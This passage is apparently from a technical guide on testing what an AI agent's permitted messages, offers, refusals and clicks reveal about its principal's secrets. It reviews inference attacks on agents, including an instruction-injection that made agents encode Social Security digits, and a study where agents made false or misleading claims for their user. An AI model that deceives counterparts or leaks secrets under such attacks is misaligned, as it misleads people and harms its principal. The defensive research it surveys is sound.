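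The first attacker in the table needs real movement records for a thousand other people, and companies have cited this requirement to dismiss the danger. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) removed it. The attacker in that paper estimates a few statistics from the published counts, generates artificial travelers that match them, and trains on those. It scored 0.99 on groups of 1,000 in two data sets, one from phone records and one from Twitter posts in Milan. The older attack did equally well on those data sets, so the difference from London's 0.5 probably comes more from the data than the method.

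The client already knows who the six members of Dana's team are, so membership inference would reveal nothing new. It would matter if her agent shared figures about a group whose membership is confidential, such as staff on reduced hours for medical reasons.

### Recovering paths from crowd counts

Counts over time can also reveal where individuals went. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) started with half-hourly counts of the phones near each of some 8,000 base stations in a Chinese city. The attack needs no other information about the individuals. It relies on three habits that most people share: they stay where they are at night, tend to keep moving in the same direction at the same speed by day, and visit much the same places from one day to the next.

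At each step, the attack predicts where each path will continue. It then matches all the paths to all the counted positions at once, in the way that minimizes the total distance between predictions and positions. Once it has a set of paths for each day, it joins each path to the most similar path from the next day.

The attack recovered 73% of the positions of 100,000 phone customers over one week, and 91% for 15,500 app users over two weeks. The recovered paths have no names attached, but more than 95% of them could be singled out by their two most visited places alone, which are usually home and work.

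These figures need some caution. In a separate experiment on the number of users, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of only about 50% for 100,000 people. They also paired each recovered path with the most similar true path before scoring it. Paths without names require some pairing, but this method favors the attack. The app users spent 76% of their time near a single base station, so a recovered path that stayed at that station throughout would score about 76%.

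The original data and code weren't public, so D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack and tested it on open data from Beijing and Porto. It still recovered paths from the counts, but the original accuracy claims "may have been overly ambitious". Their improvements to the attack raised its accuracy by up to 16%. They also note that the attack requires complete counts that cover the same people at every step.

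An agent meets that condition if it reports every half hour how many members of a fixed team are at each site. With six engineers and three sites, the client could often do the matching by hand.

### Differential privacy

All these attacks work because one person's data changes the published figures in a way that somebody can detect. Differential privacy limits that change. Take any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record. A randomized method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

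P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less any output can depend on one person. At ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record with another can make any output at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.72 times.

For totals, the usual way to achieve differential privacy is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the true answer. The noise is most likely to be near zero, and its probability falls exponentially on both sides. The noise's average size, called its scale, is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the total.

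An engineer can work between 0 and 40 hours a week, so Δ is 40 for Dana's team. With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 40 hours. The true total is 204 if Dana contributes her 24 hours and 180 if she contributes none. Any number the agent sends is at most e^(24/40) = 1.82 times as likely in one case as in the other. If the agent sends 231, the client subtracts the other five engineers' 180 hours and gets 51 for Dana, which is more than she could work.

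The noise also makes the total useless for planning, since it shifts the total by more than 120 hours in either direction 5% of the time. The same noise would hardly matter in a firm with 600 engineers and 20,400 hours, where 120 hours is 0.6% of the total. The amount of noise depends on how much one person can contribute, not on the size of the group, so the same level of privacy distorts a small group's total much more than a large group's.

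Differential privacy limits how far a release can shift an attacker's odds, whatever else the attacker knows, however much computing power it has, and even if it uses an attack nobody has invented yet. If ε = 1 and Dana's treatment affects only her own hours, a client that puts the chance of her treatment at 0.1% can't get above 0.27% from one total. But a client that starts at 2% could reach 5.3%, which is over the 5% threshold in Dana's test, because differential privacy limits only what the release adds to the client's existing suspicion. It also doesn't stop the client from learning about people in general, as medical studies do about smokers.

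The factor e^ε applies only if Dana's treatment changes only her own hours. If a colleague works more whenever she is away, the treatment changes two people's records, and the factor rises to e^(2ε).

The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as one record. In the London data, a traveler made up to 207 station visits in a week, so hiding one person's whole week takes 207 times as much noise as hiding a single visit. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that, at ε = 1, the larger noise caused an average error of about 82 times the true counts. The smaller noise caused an average error of 30%, but removed only 38% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. A method that compresses each series of counts before adding noise removed 90% of the advantage, with an average error of 70%. These reductions are for an attacker trained on counts without noise. An attacker trained on noisy counts did better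 when the noise was small.

Guan and colleagues also tested noise that hides single visits at ε = 1. Their attack still scored 0.84 on the phone data when the attacker knew only a random tenth of the target's visits. They conclude that noise is effective only if it protects a person's whole record, or at least a whole day of it. A principal told that an agent's totals have "ε = 1" therefore also needs to know whether that covers a single visit, a day or the whole record.

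When totals are released repeatedly, their ε values add. If two totals have independent noise, with ε₁ and ε₂, their factors multiply, so the pair has a combined ε of ε₁ + ε₂. Twelve weekly totals at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 12, which allows a factor of about 163,000. The client can also average the totals. If everyone's hours stay the same, averaging reduces the typical error (the standard deviation) of its estimate for Dana from 57 hours to 16. Keeping the combined ε at 1 for all twelve weeks would require noise with a scale of 480 hours in each total, and a full year of contact would require more.

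### When the agent writes a summary

Dana's agent will probably send summaries in prose rather than a table. It may write that the team can give about 200 hours next week, and that one senior engineer will join after lunch on Tuesday. The client can compare such messages to find differences, just as it can subtract one total from another. If the agent wrote last week that everybody was free on Thursday and writes this week that all but one are, the client needs only one more fact to know who is missing. Prose also adds its own risk, because a useful summary mentions exceptions, and in a team of six each exception describes a particular person.

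Trackers also work against agents whenever the counterpart can choose the group, for example by asking how many hours the engineers with site passes can give, and then asking the same about the engineers with site passes who don't lead a team. Reconstruction also works against a company agent that answers questions about thousands of customer records, even if a language model turns each question into a database query, because the attack needs only the numbers that come back. A short weekly paragraph about six people doesn't supply enough answers for reconstruction.

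The success rates for membership inference don't transfer as easily to summaries, which contain only a handful of numbers. Homer and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of averages, and a week of the London counts contains almost 100,000 numbers. But a summary also has wording, which can depend on anything the agent read, so the membership question to test is whether a particular document, such as a message from the clinic, was among the agent's sources. The tester can check this with a control run without the message in the inbox.

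Very short answers can leak in this way too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, studied Jev, a TypeSafe model that writes no text. It helps applications make decisions by choosing from a fixed list of answers and giving a probability for each. The application supplies background information that the user can't see. The researchers could infer private attributes in this information by writing inputs with conditions that made those attributes affect the answer. They also attacked NanoJev, a small local model whose training data they controlled, and found that its outputs could reveal whether a given record was in that data. The probabilities probably make such attacks easier, since a shift from 0.95 to 0.91 can carry information even when the chosen answer stays the same.

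Any further processing of a differentially private result keeps the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. A program can therefore compute the noisy total and pass only that number to the model, and any summary the model writes from it will keep the guarantee. If the model can also read the timesheets, the guarantee no longer holds. The model's own randomness is no substitute for calibrated noise. Suppose it mentions a clinic in one summary out of 1,000 when the clinic's message is in the inbox, and never otherwise. Anyone who reads that summary can be certain the message is there, so the summaries aren't differentially private for any finite ε.

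A summary about one person is harder to protect because it includes no one else's data to mask theirs. Differential privacy in its usual form guarantees that the output would be nearly the same if Dana's record were replaced with somebody else's. A message about when Dana can visit the site can't meet that guarantee and still be useful. If her agent reported only her hours with ε = 1, the noise would have the same 40-hour scale as for the team, and the client would learn almost nothing about a figure that lies between 0 and 40.

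The designer can instead apply the definition to the secret. The two data sets then describe the same Dana, once with the treatment and once without, and the output should be almost equally likely in both cases. (The output doesn't have to be a number, so the same definition can cover an agent's offers in a negotiation.)

Hiding the reason from the model that writes the message isn't enough to meet this standard, because the treatment also blocks Dana's mornings. In the earlier calculation, the pattern of blocked Tuesdays and Fridays was 80 times as likely with the treatment as without it. That corresponds to an ε of at least 4.4, however the agent words the message. To lower ε, the agent would sometimes have to report free mornings as busy or busy ones as free. If it reports a busy Tuesday morning as free, a client that sends a crew to meet Dana then will soon notice the error.

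## Testing what choices, offers and refusals reveal

Dana's agent sends items from a permitted list, but it also decides how quickly to give way on a price, which hotel to suggest and which questions to turn down. Her private information can affect all of these decisions. A counterpart can then infer that information from the decisions, even if the rule permits every field in every message.

### Reading a limit from a series of offers

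Suppose an agent buying insurance has a private price limit. It starts at $2,000 and raises its offer by the same amount each round, reaching its limit in round ten. After round two, its offer is $2,200. Two rounds have added $200, so all ten will add $1,000, and the limit is $3,000.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, uses a general version of this schedule. If S is the starting offer, L is the limit and T is the last round, the offer in round t is:

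offer = S + (L − S) × (t/T)^α

The agent raises its offer in equal steps when the exponent α is 1, and in steps that start small and grow when α is above 1. An attacker that doesn't know α needs one more offer to work out the limit. If the offers are $2,040 in round two and $2,160 in round four, the total rise from the $2,000 starting offer has gone from $40 to $160. It has quadrupled while the number of rounds has doubled, so α is 2. The $40 rise is then 4% of the distance from the starting offer to the limit, so the limit is again $3,000.

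The attacker has to know the last round to infer an agent's limit from its offers. An offer of $2,200 in round two could come from an agent that will reach a limit of $2,500 in round five, or from one with a different limit and deadline. A principal who lets the agent share its deadline as harmless logistics may therefore reveal the limit too.

Agents that follow no formula can still reveal where they will stop. In Rani's example, Alice's agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950 for health insurance. The second increase is 40% of the first, and if the increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers level off at about $3,017, close to Alice's budget of $3,000. Her agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving something about a number without revealing it, but the insurer can still estimate her budget from the offers alone.

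Dana's client can bargain over dates in the same way. Suppose its agent offers an extra $2,000 for a meeting on a Tuesday morning. If 80% of people with an ordinary commitment would move it for that money and no patient would, a patient is five times as likely to refuse as someone with an ordinary commitment. A refusal would then raise the chance of treatment from 7.4%, the earlier estimate based on the pattern of blocked mornings, to 29%.

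### Adding noise to the offers

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations, with limits spread evenly between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained two decision-tree models and a neural network to predict the limit from the record of a negotiation. A prediction counted as correct if it was within $300 of the actual limit, or 5% of the range. The models were correct 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

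The defense adds random noise to each offer, with the most noise at the start. If the noisy offer is above the limit, the agent offers the limit instead. At the recommended setting, the defense reduced the attackers' success to between 33% and 40%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took 1.43 times as long.

Rani also varied the amount of noise. The attackers' success below is the average for the three models:

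| Noise setting | Attackers correct | Final price as a share of the limit | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 88.9% | 93.2% |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| 0.25 (recommended) | 41.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 95.4% | 90.5% |

A higher share in the third column means that the simulated agent pays more, because it is a buyer that starts low and moves up toward a maximum budget. Rani mistakenly treats the share as a measure of utility, as it would be for a seller, and concludes that noise slightly improves it. With a limit of $3,000, the average price rises from $2,670 without noise to $2,724 at the recommended setting and $2,862 at the highest, presumably because sellers accept the offers that noise has raised and reject the ones it has lowered.

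### Checking the guarantee

Rani claims that the defense is differentially private, which here means that any series of offers should be almost equally likely under two nearby limits. The proof doesn't cover the version that the experiments tested.

In the schedule, the noise falls to zero in the last round, when the agent offers its full limit. Without noise, ε is infinite. Rani's experiments had three rounds and kept the noise from falling below 0.05. By Rani's formula, which divides the sensitivity of 1 by the noise, ε is then 20 for the last round and more than 4 for each of the others. A total above 28 allows a series of offers to be over a trillion times as likely under one limit as under another. The true total is higher, because this formula omits a factor that the standard one includes. Rani acknowledges that ε may be large and relies on the attackers' results as practical evidence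 of privacy.

Cutting offers off at the limit also leaks information, because it uses the secret again after the agent has added the noise. An agent with a limit of $3,000 can never offer $3,050, so a single offer of $3,050 rules that limit out. Rani's theorem therefore assumes that the agent cuts its offers off at a public ceiling above the limit, and Rani recommends doing this in practice. This would close the gap in the proof, but the agent would sometimes offer more than its principal can pay.

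The cutoff also allows a very simple attack, which is to guess the highest offer seen. In the last round, the agent adds noise to the limit and cuts the result off at the limit, so half of these offers equal the limit exactly and another 34% fall short of it by less than 0.05. If Rani measured the noise and the 5% tolerance on the same scale, this guess will be right at least 84% of the time when a negotiation reaches the last round. The trained models did far worse, so either few negotiations got that far or the models were weak attackers.

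One weakness of the three attack models was that Rani trained them on negotiations without noise and then tested them on negotiations with it. A version of the neural network that adapted to the noise was right 34.1% of the time instead of 32.5%, and Rani takes this small gain as a sign that the defense is robust. But one of the decision-tree models had already reached 40.2% without adapting. The three models' average accuracy also differed by about four points between two runs at the same setting, so a gain of 1.6 points is hard to interpret. A better test would adapt the strongest model and let it choose its counteroffers, which Rani leaves to future work. It should also include the agent's response times, because Rani lists them as a source of leakage and the noise doesn't change them.

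### Choices that a request leaves open

Agents also reveal private information when they carry out ordinary requests, as in the restaurant and catering example from Li and colleagues. Their attack, UMPeek, counts a choice as evidence only if the request left that choice open. If the client asks for a vegetarian restaurant and the agent suggests one, the client learns nothing about Dana's diet.

Li and colleagues ran 48,969 evaluations on four benchmarks and three memory systems. They scored attacks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the attacker's claims that are correct with the share of the true facts that the attacker finds. UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven rival attacks scored 0.100. Most of the rivals were built to extract stored text or manipulate the agent, so this comparison overstates UMPeek's advantage. A fairer comparison, on a balanced subset, is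 between two versions of UMPeek that each asked about 15 follow-up questions. UMPeek scored 0.651 when it chose its questions adaptively and 0.281 when it asked a fixed series. The text of the agent's first response alone yielded a score of 0.003.

Some of these scores probably include direct disclosure. The highest score, about 0.8, came from a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations, where the answer may simply state the fact.

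UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. Li and colleagues gave each service invented conversation histories, confirmed that it had stored 20 facts from them, and allowed each attack three requests per fact. UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best rival 0.180, though on Google's service the difference was within the margin of error. In one case, the attacker asked for lesser-known places in Iceland, got suggestions that suited a photographer, and correctly inferred an interest in travel photography. The test covered only facts that the services were known to have stored, so it doesn't show how much of a real user's memory an attacker could recover.

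Li and colleagues then tested three defenses against up to 16 follow-up questions. With the first, which checks whether each response shares information appropriately, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much as it did without a defense. With the second, which assesses how the person asking could use the response, it recovered about 90% as much. The third compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without the user's private information, and withholds choices once the differences together give too much evidence about that information. It reduced the average F1 to 0.187, about 38% of the undefended level.

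The third defense made the agent less useful, since personal agents often help by making choices that depend on private information. On one benchmark, the agent's task score was 0.48 under this defense, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two. But on two other benchmarks, the agent was more useful under the third defense than under the first. The defense's record of earlier requests contributed little. Removing it raised F1 only from 0.179 to 0.190 on a smaller sample, while removing the comparison raised F1 to 0.242 and lowered the task score on all four benchmarks.

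The comparison resembles the control run in Dana's test, which repeats a case with the treatment removed. A tester can use the comparison to find choices that leak, but an agent that withholds those choices creates a new signal, because it goes silent exactly when private information matters. UMPeek never counts an omission as evidence, so the 0.187 may understate what an attacker could recover by considering what the agent withheld.

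### When a refusal gives the answer away

Database researchers have studied this problem in systems that refuse risky questions. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, explains it with two examples from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In the first, a database holds three numbers, and an auditor refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal one of them. Somebody asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and gets a refusal.

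Suppose an auditor withholds any answer that would reveal an individual number, and refuses to give the largest of three numbers known to add up to 15. The largest can't be less than 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would leave several possibilities for each number, and the auditor would have given it. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5, just as the answer would have.

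In the second example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal one of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first and second numbers, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50, which rules out a second number close to 100. The first two are therefore between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

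An agent that decides case by case what is too sensitive to explain can make the same mistake. Suppose it explains absences for ordinary reasons, such as a training course, but refuses to explain sensitive ones. If 3% of absences are sensitive and a third of those are medical, a refusal raises the chance of a medical reason from 1% to 33%. If the agent refuses every time, the chance stays at 1%. Dana's sharing rule avoids this mistake because it forbids giving any reason, which is one advantage of a fixed rule over an agent's judgment.

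A delay can show the client that a question touched on something sensitive, even if the eventual answer is bland. For example, an agent that asks its principal before sending anything sensitive may answer most questions in seconds but take an hour to answer one. The tester should therefore give the attacker the time of each message as well as its content.

### Refusals that the asker can predict

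*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes an auditor that decides whether to refuse a question without looking at the data, using only that question and the earlier questions and answers. The asker also knows these and could work out the decision itself, so it learns nothing new from a refusal.

This safety requires more refusals. After giving a sum of 15, the auditor has to consider every set of three numbers with that sum. One of those sets is 5, 5 and 5, for which giving the largest number would reveal all three. The auditor therefore always refuses to give the largest number, even when the actual numbers are 2, 4 and 9 and the answer would be safe. Later work, such as *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), deals with askers who mix sums, maximums, minimums and other kinds of question.

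Dana's agent could use this approach to limit what the client learns about her mornings. Suppose it stops answering questions about any half-day it has reported as busy three weeks in a row. The client knows those three answers, so it can predict the refusal. The client also can't use the clinic's closure to test its suspicion, because the agent will refuse to discuss that morning whether or not Dana is free. If the agent instead refused only in weeks when the calendar showed a treatment, an answer in the week of the closure would confirm the client's suspicion.

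The rule would also make scheduling harder, because the agent would refuse to discuss Monday mornings if Dana always has a team meeting then. And it can't take back the three answers the client already has. Simulatable auditing prevents refusals from leaking more information, but the auditor still has to judge correctly which answers are safe, and that judgment depends on what it assumes the asker knows from other sources.

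A language model that has read the calendar may not apply such a rule consistently, so it is safer to put the decision in a separate program that can read the message history but not the calendar. To check this, the tester can run the same case with and without the treatment, keeping the earlier messages and the new question identical. If the agent refuses more often in one run than the other, its refusals depend on the secret.

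### When a counterpart insists on a reason

A plain refusal is harder to maintain when somebody keeps asking why. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) tested this in *Trilemma*, using a simulated company where four employees had their agents divide two tasks. Bob, an engineer, had to work on one task, and either Alice or Carol had to join him. Alice and Carol had each told colleagues in confidence that they wouldn't work with Bob because he had harassed them. The agent chairing the discussion kept asking what the actual obstacle was.

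An agent in Alice's position could reveal the reason, mislead the others, refuse to explain or give in and take the task with Bob. Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with three levels of confidentiality instruction, giving 140 agents at each level. An agent could do more than one of these things:

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled without a false claim |
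|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Standard | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% |

The 1% covers only what agents stated, not what colleagues could infer. Bob's place on his task was fixed, so an agent that kept refusing that task without giving a reason would make people wonder about Bob. When somebody proposed a coin flip, the agents usually objected on procedural grounds. An employee with only a mild preference would probably have accepted, so the objection is evidence of a strong preference.

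Agents often recognized the need for confidentiality at the start but checked their final messages only for explicit mentions of names and incidents. One wrote that "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me", which doesn't name Bob but still lets everyone infer that he is the problem.

A false or misleading reason can also give the secret away if the counterpart can check it. In another experiment, a colleague asked Alice to take on some work at the only time Bob could meet. As Alice's agent, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the work in 8 of 10 runs and then presented it as a fixed commitment. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked to move the same commitment. A coworker who had seen the agent do that before could notice the difference. Telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce false claims. Of 100 agents, 28 made false claims without that instruction,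 compared with 30 of 100 with it.

These percentages come from one scenario with ten runs per model at each level, so they may not apply to other disputes. Dana's test should still include a client that keeps asking why she can't come on Tuesday. A safe agent would reply that it never shares reasons, and would give the same reply if the reason were a dentist's appointment or another client. The control run should include these other reasons, because a refusal that sounds firmer or more apologetic when the reason is medical also leaks information.

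### Leaks caused by avoiding the secret

Strong instructions can also make a model leak a secret by avoiding it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tested this by giving eight models a secret number, telling them never to reveal it, and asking for ordinary things such as a list of random numbers of the same length. The models tended to leave the secret number out of these lists.

Suppose a model's secret is 47, and it writes numbers from 00 to 99, choosing evenly among all of them except 47. After 1,000 numbers, there is about a 0.4% chance that at least one other number is still missing, so the absence of 47 reveals the secret. Real models don't choose evenly, so the researchers trained an attacker on each model's responses with known secrets to learn how the secret changed them.

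The attacker recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. For eight-digit secrets, it recovered at most 41% of the individual digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

Several results suggest that avoidance causes the leak. When the researchers put other numbers next to the secret, the attacker could recover only the protected one. Models that avoided the secret more also leaked more, although this correlation came mainly from the difference between models that leaked and models that hardly did. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker got 5% of digits right when the instruction was one short line, which is no better than chance, and 64% when it was a long, emphatic policy.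 Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely under every wording.

In the experiment with Bob, stronger instructions nearly eliminated direct disclosure, while here they made inference much easier. The two experiments used different models and very different secrets, so they don't show that one instruction would have both effects. But anyone testing a stronger instruction should measure direct disclosure and inference separately, because inference can become easier even as direct disclosure falls.

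A missing value is unusually easy to spot in a list of random numbers, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing about the digits. The researchers therefore also tested ordinary tasks with user memories, such as health conditions and financial events. The attacker had to tell whether a given memory was in the model's context when it wrote the response. At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the memories, compared with 8.2% for a judge that looked for them in the text. If one person in 1,000 is in treatment, a detection at those rates raises the probability that a user is in treatment from 0.1% to only about 0.6%. Combining many messages could reveal more, but the test covered a single user profile, so it's hard to say how much more.

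In the same study's attack on US Social Security numbers, the attacker instead sent malicious instructions that made the agent encode the digits in its punctuation. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the number in plain text in 69 of 70 trials, so that result is mostly direct disclosure and doesn't show what a passive reader could infer.

### Clicks, filters and searches

An agent that uses websites also leaves a record of its clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for invented users, with 180 tasks and 1,080 runs. Each agent received some facts it needed and others it didn't. For example, an agent buying glucose test strips for a divorced woman would need to know about the diabetes but not the divorce. It could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or clicking on a product for divorce parties.

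With GPT-4o, Roh and colleagues counted 1,498 clicks and similar actions that directly referred to an unneeded fact, and 290 cases where the agent typed one. A filter that reads only outgoing text would therefore miss most of these disclosures. On eBay, however, one of the two agent frameworks disclosed more of these facts by typing than by clicking. When an observer would have to infer the fact, the same framework revealed it through typed text in 387 cases, such as a search that mentioned a single mother, and through clicks and scrolling in 103.

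The counts don't show how often a website could have worked out the facts, because the language model that judged each action had the list of unneeded facts and the agent's stated next goal, which a website wouldn't have. Without them, a click on a wireless speaker may reveal nothing to the site. A test for Dana should give the attacker only the log that the site would have, and ask it to guess the facts.

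In a small trial with 13 of the invented users, Roh and colleagues told the agent not to use irrelevant information, and its disclosures rose from 59 to 86 per 100 actions. Removing the unneeded facts before the agent started worked much better, and in most settings the agent also completed more of its tasks. Dana can remove the facts about her treatment before her agent books a hotel, since the booking doesn't require them.

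## Testing many permitted items together

Dana's client receives her availability, her travel needs and her team's totals, and can use them together. The easiest way to combine clues is with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before any messages, the odds that Dana is in treatment are 1 to 999. The blocked mornings are 80 times as likely with a treatment as without one, so they raise the odds to 80/999, or about 0.08, which is equivalent to the 7.4% probability calculated earlier. Each further clue multiplies the odds again, provided it is independent of the others.

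Suppose Dana's agent also asks for refundable tickets on every trip. Say 60% of people in treatment do this, because they may feel too ill to travel, and so do 3% of everyone else. The request is then 20 times as likely to come from a patient:

odds = (1/999) × 80 × 20 ≈ 1.6

P(treatment | both clues) = 1.6 / 2.6 ≈ 62%

The ticket request alone would have raised the probability from 0.1% to 2%, which is below the 5% at which the client would pay for a second supplier.

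Much weaker clues can also add up. A clue that only doubles the odds raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, and hardly anybody would remove such an item from a permitted list. Six of these clues multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 6%. A tester who checked each item separately against the 5% threshold would pass all six.

### Correlated clues

The 62% figure assumes that the clues are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Of 100,000 people in jobs like Dana's, 80 patients and 999 others have the pattern of blocked mornings. Under this assumption, those 999 ask for refundable tickets as rarely as anybody else, so about 30 of them do, along with 48 of the patients. Patients therefore make up 48 of the 78 people who match both clues, or about 62%.

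But people with two fixed mornings a week may well want refundable tickets whatever the mornings are for, because their plans depend on somebody else's timetable. If 15% of the non-patients ask for refundable tickets, the people asking include 48 patients and 150 others, and the probability is only 24%. The second clue then multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 20. Dana's Monday night flight mostly repeats what the calendar already showed, so it should multiply the odds by little more than 1.

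Multiplication can also understate what the client learns. Suppose one list gives staff numbers with reasons for leave, and another gives staff numbers with names. Neither list alone reveals anything about Dana's health, so each multiplies the odds by 1, but anyone with both lists can look up why she took leave.

It is therefore safer to simulate whole principals, whose calendars, trips and timesheets affect one another, and give the attacker all the messages together than to multiply the results of separate attacks. This takes many cases because, with the numbers above, only about 15 in 10,000 simulated people without a treatment would show both clues, so a test with 1,000 such people would find one or two. The tester can then leave out one kind of message at a time to see which kinds the attack depends on.

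### Aggregation and inference in databases

Designers of military databases were the first to treat this problem systematically. In a multilevel database, every item has a security level, every user has a clearance, and the system returns only items that the user's clearance covers. Designers worried that a user without clearance could ask several unclassified questions and work out something classified from the answers. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) traces the problem back to at least 1982.

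Researchers divided this into two problems, inference and aggregation. *NCSC Technical Report*, a US government guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for people who build such databases, defines inference as deducing higher-level information from lower-level data. For aggregation, it uses the computer scientist Teresa Lunt's 1989 definition, in which somebody explicitly classifies a collection at a higher level than its items. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is secret as a whole although each entry is unclassified.

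In an inference problem, the items imply a separate secret fact, whereas in an aggregation problem the collection itself has the label, and it may be unclear why. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the telephone book's label is meant to protect the size of the staff, the size of each department or the identity of people with special skills. They argue that an agency has to settle this before it can write a sensible rule.

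Some agencies classified groups of records by counting them. At a 1991 workshop, whose papers appear in Burns (1993), *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, one participant described army systems that treated more than five records together as secret and fewer as unclassified. Others replied that the real secret was what a reader could infer from the records. Limiting Dana's agent to sharing four weeks of her calendar would have the same weakness, because four weeks that include a clinic closure can reveal more than twelve weeks that don't.

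Sushil Jajodia's survey in the same volume separately discusses the case where only the link between two items is secret. For example, a company may let everyone see a list of employees and a list of salaries, but not who earns what. The company can protect the links by storing them in a third table and classifying only that table. This works because the designer knows exactly which link to hide, whereas Dana's client makes the link itself by comparing her calendar with a clinic's timetable.

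In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) proposed that designers name the specific secrets in a database and control how much the system discloses about each one. Dana's test also starts by naming the secret.

### Compilations and mosaics

US secrecy rules have a version of this requirement. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That link must meet the standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it, so size alone is not enough to classify a compilation.

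Government lawyers have gone further in freedom of information disputes, arguing under the "mosaic theory" that an agency may withhold a harmless item because an adversary could combine it with other pieces. The legal scholar David Pozen accepted the basic idea in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), but criticized how agencies used it after the September 2001 attacks. Nobody can disprove a claim that some unknown adversary may hold the missing pieces, and the claim could justify withholding almost anything.

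An overcautious agent could make the same mistake, since any free slot might reveal something sensitive when combined with other information. The tester can avoid it by naming that other information, such as the clinic's timetable and the ticket request, and measuring how much more someone could infer by adding the slot.

### Raising labels

The most direct remedy is to classify enough of the harmless items that nobody can complete the inference, but then people who need those items can no longer use them. Ashby and colleagues point out that an organization has to give employees the information they need for their jobs, keep costs down and deal with outsiders, and that higher classification levels can interfere with all three.

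Jajodia gives the example of a plane whose destination is secret. The amount of fuel it needs is a clue to the destination, but if the fuel figure were treated as secret, everyone who fuels planes would need a secret clearance. If many destinations need the same amount, he considers it reasonable to accept the small leak. Dana's calendar is similarly ambiguous because other people also have fixed mornings, but the ticket request removes much of that ambiguity. Her agent could treat Tuesday and Friday mornings as sensitive and refuse to discuss them, but it would then have trouble arranging anything on those days.

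### Keeping a history

A system can check each new answer against the user's history instead of restricting items for everyone. The query auditors in the earlier examples work much this way. Dana's agent could send the first two clues and refuse the third. Jajodia warns that checking the whole history may be too cumbersome in practice and that the check finds only a few kinds of inference.

The history also leaves out everything the user learned elsewhere. Jajodia calls this the biggest problem in the field, because no one can determine precisely what a user knows. Many researchers therefore adopted a "closed-world assumption", which limits the analysis to inferring facts in the database from other facts in it. This makes the problem manageable, but in Dana's case it would exclude the clinic's timetable and the client's memory of how she looked at the last meeting.

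Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, also in Burns's volume, suggested a way to include some outside knowledge. Their program looks for chains of reasoning that would reach the secret if the user knew one or two additional facts, and it rates each missing fact by how likely the user is to know it. A chain is a serious risk if the user is likely to know the missing facts. In Dana's case, the missing fact might be that a nearby clinic treats patients on Tuesdays and Fridays, which the client can look up in a minute. Somebody still has to think of the right facts and estimate who knows them.

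### A wall between clients

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash turned a rule from the financial industry into a formal model. The model groups companies by line of business. An analyst may choose any one company in each group and read its confidential files, but may not then open the files of any other company in that group. For example, an analyst who has seen Oil Company A's files can still open a bank's files but not Oil Company B's.

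The wall also has to block indirect leaks. If the analyst copied facts about Oil Company A into the bank's file, a colleague who worked for the bank and Oil Company B could read them there. The model therefore forbids analysts from writing to one company's file while they can read another company's undisguised data. An analyst who has read both Oil Company A's and the bank's files can't write to either.

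Under Brewer and Nash's rules, a firm also needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest group, and nobody can compare two rivals unless somebody first disguises the data. Brewer and Nash assume that such disguises work and do not address inference. The wall is also based only on what a user has opened on the computer, so a new analyst who spent ten years at Oil Company B starts with no recorded access to its information.

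Dana's agent could use a similar wall between kinds of information. A counterpart that had received her availability could not receive her travel needs, or vice versa. The client would then never see both the blocked mornings and the ticket request, but it also could not plan a site visit with her.

### Agents that each hold one piece

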